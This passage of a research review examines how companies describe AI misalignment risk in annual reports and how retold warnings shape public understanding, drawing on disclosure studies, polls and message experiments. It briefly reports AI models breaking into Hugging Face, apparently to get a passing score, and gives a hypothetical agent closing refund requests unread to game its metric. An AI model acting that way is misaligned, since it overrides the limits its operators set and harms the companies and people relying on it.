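A company that only names a risk tells investors little. Jaworski and Sutton graded passages as boilerplate, moderate or substantive, and gave an example of each. Their boilerplate example is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". The moderate example, "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations", names an area of risk but doesn't explain how the harm would come about or what the company is doing to prevent it. In the substantive example, a company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date.

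In 2025, 643 of the 1,561 UK reports mentioned a risk from AI, but only 67 counted as substantive, or 4.3% of all reports, up from 0.3% in 2020. Of the reports that mentioned a risk, 78.5% were moderate and 11% were boilerplate. Most of these reports named a recognisable risk without elaborating, so the usual complaint that companies fill their reports with boilerplate is not quite right, at least for the UK. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues described boilerplate as common in the US filings, but they didn't measure it.

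The 4.3% figure probably understates how many reports contain any useful detail. Each report received the most common grade among its risk passages, so a report with one detailed passage and five vague ones didn't count as substantive.

The language model was good at finding risk passages but less reliable at sorting them by type. Jaworski and Sutton tested it on 474 passages that one person had labelled. It found 97% of the passages that described an AI risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks were correct. They settled the final labels after seeing where the model disagreed, which may have raised its scores slightly. When the model sorted risks into the ten categories, its answers overlapped with the human labels by an average of only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They reported no human check of the grades for detail, so the rise in mentions is much better established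 than the 4.3% figure.

### Why companies leave misalignment out

None of the studies asked companies why they had omitted a risk. Several explanations are plausible, but some fit the evidence better than others.

Disclosure rules probably explain much of this omission. US companies must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities, and UK companies must describe their principal risks and uncertainties. Neither requirement obviously obliges a supermarket chain to tell shareholders about a danger to civilisation. UK figures also suggest that rules affect what companies report. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on London's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, a market with lighter rules. On AIM, 30.4% of reports described using AI, so companies there were not simply ignoring it. But AIM companies also tend to be smaller, so the rules may not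 account for the whole difference.

Such rules can't fully explain the worldwide study's findings, because 316 of its 539 documents were not annual reports. Companies can put whatever they like in a statement of AI principles, yet misalignment was almost absent from those too. Misalignment can also hurt a company directly. A shop will lose customers if its AI agent closes refund requests without reading them. In July 2026, after the researchers had finished collecting documents for all three studies, OpenAI's misaligned models broke into Hugging Face. Companies may now see misalignment as a risk to their own business, and their next annual reports will be a better test of this explanation.

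Lawyers' preference for safe, standard wording explains vagueness better than it explains omission. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that a company may choose to be vague because specific statements could create liability or worry investors. But in the US, leaving out a serious risk can also lead to legal action, so the safest course is to name the risk and promise nothing, which is roughly what a moderate passage does. A cautious lawyer should therefore be willing to add misalignment, since it would take only a few words. Lawyers might still leave it out if they copy standard wording from earlier filings that didn't mention it, but none of the studies traced how wording spreads.

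A bank or a retailer might also leave misalignment out of its report because it regards the problem as the developer's job. The experts partly agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated responsibility for misalignment at 4.9 for general-purpose developers and 3.8 for deployers, the companies that put AI systems to use. These ratings also imply that developers should mention misalignment in their own reports, but only two of the 13 did.

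Companies also said little about their own responsibilities. The experts gave deployers their highest responsibility score, 4.7, for risks from interactions between AI systems, but only 1% of the deployers in the top 100 acknowledged such risks. In the US filings, the largest technology firms, like the security vendors, discussed misuse more readily than bad behavior by the models themselves. They tended to blame risks to society on misuse by other people. Meta, for instance, warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" how third parties use its technology.

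The best explanation for this pattern is that companies mention an AI risk when they can picture it as a lawsuit, a hack or a lost sale. Discrimination first harms people outside the company, but it can quickly become a lawsuit. Until recently, few such cases involved misalignment. This explanation is an inference, and interviews with the people who draft the reports could show that it is wrong.

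Leaving a risk out of a report doesn't show that a company denies it, because the company may be managing the risk without mentioning it or may consider it too small to report. Of the top 100, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a risk. A rule that a person must approve every payment would limit the damage from a misaligned agent, whether or not the company calls the problem misalignment. Acknowledging a risk also doesn't show that a company has done anything about it.

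Annual reports are a particularly poor guide to whether AI has already caused harm. Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of the 9,821 reports described any such harm. They concluded that this was because companies report incidents elsewhere rather than because incidents are rare.

### What the reports can't show about blogs and marketing

These studies don't measure how companies explain AI warnings to customers. Saeri and colleagues excluded marketing, advice to other companies, and most speeches, so they would probably have missed what executives say on earnings calls. Many of the companies that retell AI warnings are also too small for the sample or not publicly listed. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are large and listed, but they were not among the 200 companies either.

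The reports are still useful to compare with sales pitches, because a company has to be more careful in a legal filing. If a vendor tells customers that AI agents are a grave new danger but tells investors only about competition and compliance, customers might reasonably ask why. None of the three studies made this comparison, but anyone could make it for a listed vendor, since both kinds of document are public.

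IBM and Salesforce appear both in the worldwide study and among the companies whose explanations of alignment and safety differed. IBM was one of the two companies that acknowledged misalignment, and its long explainer covers unintended goals. The researchers found no acknowledgement of misalignment from Salesforce, and its principles for AI agents don't mention unintended goals. Both companies treated the subject the same way for customers and investors, but two cases are too few to show that companies usually do. A company that leaves misalignment out of its annual report may still explain it well on its blog.

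## Effects on public understanding of alignment concerns

Blog posts and annual reports show what companies told people, but not what those people believed afterwards. Someone who reads a security firm's account of the Hugging Face break-in might understand misalignment better, or might only learn to be careful with passwords. Researchers have tested how people respond to several kinds of messages about AI, and their results are more relevant to some of these outcomes than to others.

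### Four possible effects

Retellings could plausibly affect readers in four ways. People might think less about alignment because familiar harms, such as data leaks, take up their attention. They might learn the word "alignment" but associate it with bias or privacy. They might dismiss the warnings as marketing. The only helpful effect is that a familiar example could help people grasp an unfamiliar danger or act on it.

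| Effect | What a reader might conclude | What researchers should find if it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Data leaks are the real problem with AI | People who read about familiar harms worry less about losing control of AI |
| Dilution | Misalignment is when a hiring tool is biased | People recognise the word but pick the wrong example of it |
| Discounting | The labs say this to look important | People believe a warning less when a lab gives it, or when they hear what the lab stands to gain |
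| Access | If an agent will break into a company to pass a test, a stronger one might do worse | People who read a familiar example explain the danger better, or do more about it |

A poll about concern would detect displacement fairly easily but could miss dilution completely. Someone who thinks misalignment means biased hiring software might tell a pollster she is very worried about it, and the pollster would count her among those who share the labs' fear. Access also has two separate parts, because people can support a rule without understanding the danger behind it.

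### How a warning changes on the way

Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a general model of this process in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor. In their model, news of a danger passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, officials and campaigners. Each station can strengthen some parts of the message, weaken others, and add or remove material. People then respond, perhaps by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and those responses can affect others who were never near the original danger.

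Downstream companies fit the model well as stations, which strengthen some parts of a warning and weaken others. Most of the security firms that explained the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, emphasized its lessons about access and played down the AI models' own conduct. A retelling can therefore make readers more alarmed overall while telling them less about alignment. The model describes how this could happen, but it doesn't predict which parts of a warning companies will keep.

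In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans give some evidence on what gets lost. They held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets. Their interviewees coped with a fast-moving subject by relying on a few ready-made ideas. For example, they mostly placed AI systems somewhere between a tool and a coworker, although other researchers distinguish several kinds of machine autonomy.

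The researchers warn that this kind of simplification could make a message backfire. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" might become "superintelligence is coming", which could excite investors instead of worrying them. They cite Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. The researchers present this mechanism as plausible but did not measure how often it occurs.

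One interviewee, identified as Paul, had sat on an ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard for AI. He argued that a system doing as it was told can't be the villain, and that the blame belongs to "the person who gave the order". This is sensible about misuse, but it doesn't account for misalignment, in which a system does something nobody told it to do. Another interviewee, Sergio, said he stops listening completely when he hears a word like "catastrophic". Both men work in AI, so inexperience with the technology doesn't explain their reactions. But the researchers did not seek a representative sample even of AI professionals, and the interviews can't show how common either view is among the public.

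### Whether one danger crowds out another

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best experiments on the critics' claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms AI is already doing. The three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

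The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

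Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI was capable of causing. They decided that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they asked all three questions.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a result as more than chance when this value is below 0.05.

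| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
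| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates showed an increase in concern, although only one of those increases was statistically significant. The seventh, from the second experiment, was a fall of 0.42 that narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The results therefore weigh against the critics' claim, at least for people who have just read a few headlines.

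People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps many had already rated the immediate harms near the top of the scale, or the existential risks were too abstract for them to imagine the consequences. In the second case, people may have become more worried about the risks without understanding them much better.

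These experiments can't show the effects on institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could shift towards future risks even if individual concern stayed the same. That possibility is separate from what the public understands.

More importantly for company retellings, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether news of extinction lowers concern about familiar harms. Displacement would run the other way, with talk of familiar harms lowering concern about losing control. Their finding that people still worry about familiar harms after seeing news of extinction doesn't show what would happen if a company turned a warning about losing control into a story about familiar harms.

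The group that read only about immediate risks comes closer to testing whether such coverage displaces concern about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi's article plots that group's ratings but doesn't estimate how much the headlines changed that concern. Their data are public, so another researcher could calculate it. The estimate still wouldn't show the effect of retelling a warning about one risk as a warning about another, because the headlines were ordinary news about present harms.

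Swoboda and colleagues suggest that talk of existential risk could distract people from current harms if it was very abstract and explicitly played those harms down. By the same reasoning, a retelling that calls extinction a distraction is more likely to displace the original concern than one that only adds a section on privacy.

### Concrete harms and the willingness to act

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think campaigners should talk about it less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public will press for AI rules if campaigners start with jobs and children rather than extinction. The four researchers come from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, and the agency Blue State. They set out to find messages that would mobilise people.

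An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate scores. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

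This method ranks messages well because people have to choose between them, but it is less good at showing whether a message works. One message will always come last, even if all 18 would have moved people. Participants also only predicted what they would do. In separate focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the problem with politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

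A British trial apparently measured behaviour as well. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction also came last in the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Job losses did better there, but that test did not include environmental harms.

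Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for this. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with dangers that resemble their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that rules people demand for familiar reasons could also reduce unfamiliar risks. Parents alarmed by a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide might win mandatory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. Regulators could later use the same powers on systems that might escape control. The researchers concede that a campaign could also win only age limits or parental controls, which would do little about misalignment.

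The parents don't need to understand alignment to accept that argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people supported six AI policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People might give that answer because they worry about deepfakes, electricity bills or extinction, so support for regulation is weak evidence of what they understand.

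How people understand misalignment starts to matter when they have to choose between remedies. A voter who thinks it means bias may be satisfied with a fairness audit, and a company director who thinks it means leaked data may be satisfied with a filter. Both would support action on "AI risk" and think these measures had largely solved the problem.

### What a real incident adds

The focus groups also give the best evidence that a familiar or concrete story can make the larger danger believable. In late July 2026, Engagious ran dial tests of scripts with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. It then revised the scripts and tested them again in August.

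The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face. They report that this version had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that people stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering.

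This only loosely supports the access effect. Engagious gives no sample size, had no control group, and changed other parts of the script at the same time. The researchers were also looking for a persuasive case for regulation, and they measured whether people found the danger plausible, not whether they could explain it. Someone might be horrified that an AI hacked a company without understanding that the agents were mostly trying to get a passing score.

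The second script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and people responded with examples including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The films may have helped, because they gave people something to compare the incident with. But the machines in *The Terminator* set out to destroy humanity, which could lead viewers to look for malice, and the Hugging Face agents did not need malice to act as they did.

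Earlier writers expected such films to do more harm than good. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats failures of communication as a risk in itself and quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who feared that a public used to Hollywood disasters would be hard to persuade of real ones. The Engagious results suggest that an actual incident may partly solve this problem, because people can recognise the film in the incident and still know that it happened.

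Details about individuals may also help. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, all the stories people read about harm from AI raised their concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than those about statistics, apparently because people found them more vivid. This gives a vendor's story about harm to one company an advantage over a warning about humanity. A vivid story about an ordinary data leak has the same advantage, so vividness could just as easily help ordinary risks displace alignment concerns.

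Longer explanations can change minds too. At a Harvard book event, a speaker made the case that AI could threaten humanity and then joined a two-sided conversation about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reported that the median attendee's estimate of the risk, if nobody impeded AI's development, rose from 50% to 70%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found larger changes in views among people who had known less about the subject. The 89 people surveyed had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the general public might respond quite differently. Few readers of a client note will hear the argument at the length the attendees did.

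### What people know about losing control

Most Americans have heard of AI, but not necessarily of alignment. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of adults surveyed in February 2026 had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% had heard a little. But most people in Engagious' August groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, about a month after OpenAI disclosed its part in it. For much of the public, not having heard the warnings at all may be a bigger problem than hearing a version distorted by companies.

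A few survey questions come closer to misalignment. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Taken literally, this means that these systems can't pursue a goal nobody gave them. But some respondents may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a question before it answers, so the figure probably overstates how many would say misalignment is impossible.

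The same survey found widespread doubt about AI's reliability. Only 22.3% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that these systems make the right decisions without human supervision, and 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. Many people therefore know that AI makes mistakes, but misalignment is harder to picture because a misaligned system can be very good at what it does. The models that broke into Hugging Face were good at hacking, and better accuracy would not have made them safer.

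The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans more directly about what AI can do. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer did so for its ability to resist being shut down. The Institute campaigns on these risks, but its questions are useful because they test knowledge rather than concern. Still, someone who knows that AI can deceive people might assume that it does so only when a scammer tells it to.

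It is also unclear whether concern about losing control is falling. According to the entrepreneur's post, the Seismic Foundation found that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, say it has held steady at around 60% in various polls. The polls may have worded their questions differently, but until somebody compares the wording, neither trend is reliable evidence of displacement.

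### Distrust of the messenger

People discount an AI company's warning only if their distrust of the company makes them believe the warning less. The distrust itself is common. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42% of people across five countries think AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% think they do. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey covered in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

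People who distrust AI companies could easily find their warnings more believable, since a company's carelessness is a good reason to worry. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found a similar pattern in March and April, when it quoted Musk's statement that AI is a bigger danger than nuclear warheads and asked Americans about their trust in him. His warnings made an impression on many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

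The conservatives in Engagious' first round are better evidence for discounting, because warnings from three executives failed to persuade them. But Engagious does not show that the conservatives suspected a sales pitch. They may have disliked these executives or found the danger implausible no matter who described it.

Business readers encounter the explanation that AI risk warnings serve commercial interests. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), for example, called such talk effective for fundraising but a frightening pitch to consumers. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans also observe that "marketing ploy" is a ready-made way to dismiss alarming claims about AI. Neither source shows how many people change their minds after hearing this explanation. A direct test would give all participants the same warning and tell only half of them what its author stood to gain.

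### Testing the retellings themselves

Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines, Trippenbach and colleagues showed them short campaign messages, and Engagious played them scripts. None of these studies tested a vendor's blog post, a law firm's client note or a consultancy's explainer, so whether company retellings cause displacement or dilution remains conjecture. The earlier table of company definitions shows that readers could learn a narrower meaning of "misaligned", but it doesn't show that any did. Discounting has some indirect support. Access has the most support, but only for the claim that familiar examples make the danger believable. Whether they also improve anyone's understanding of alignment is conjecture.

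Researchers could easily test how these retellings affect public understanding by giving one group OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face incident, a second group a security vendor's retelling, and a third an unrelated article of the same length. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on humanlike wording, is a useful model for the questions. Participants answered questions about loss of control, responsibility for harm and the value of safety testing, and wrote about AI in their own words.

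The researchers could test for dilution by asking participants which of three cases best matches the incident: a biased hiring tool, a thief with a stolen password, or an agent that closes refund requests without reading them because its score depends on closing them. They could test for displacement by comparing the second group's concern about loss of control with the third's. They would also need to repeat the questions some weeks later, since a security manager may read one account of OpenAI's models and then many articles about passwords.
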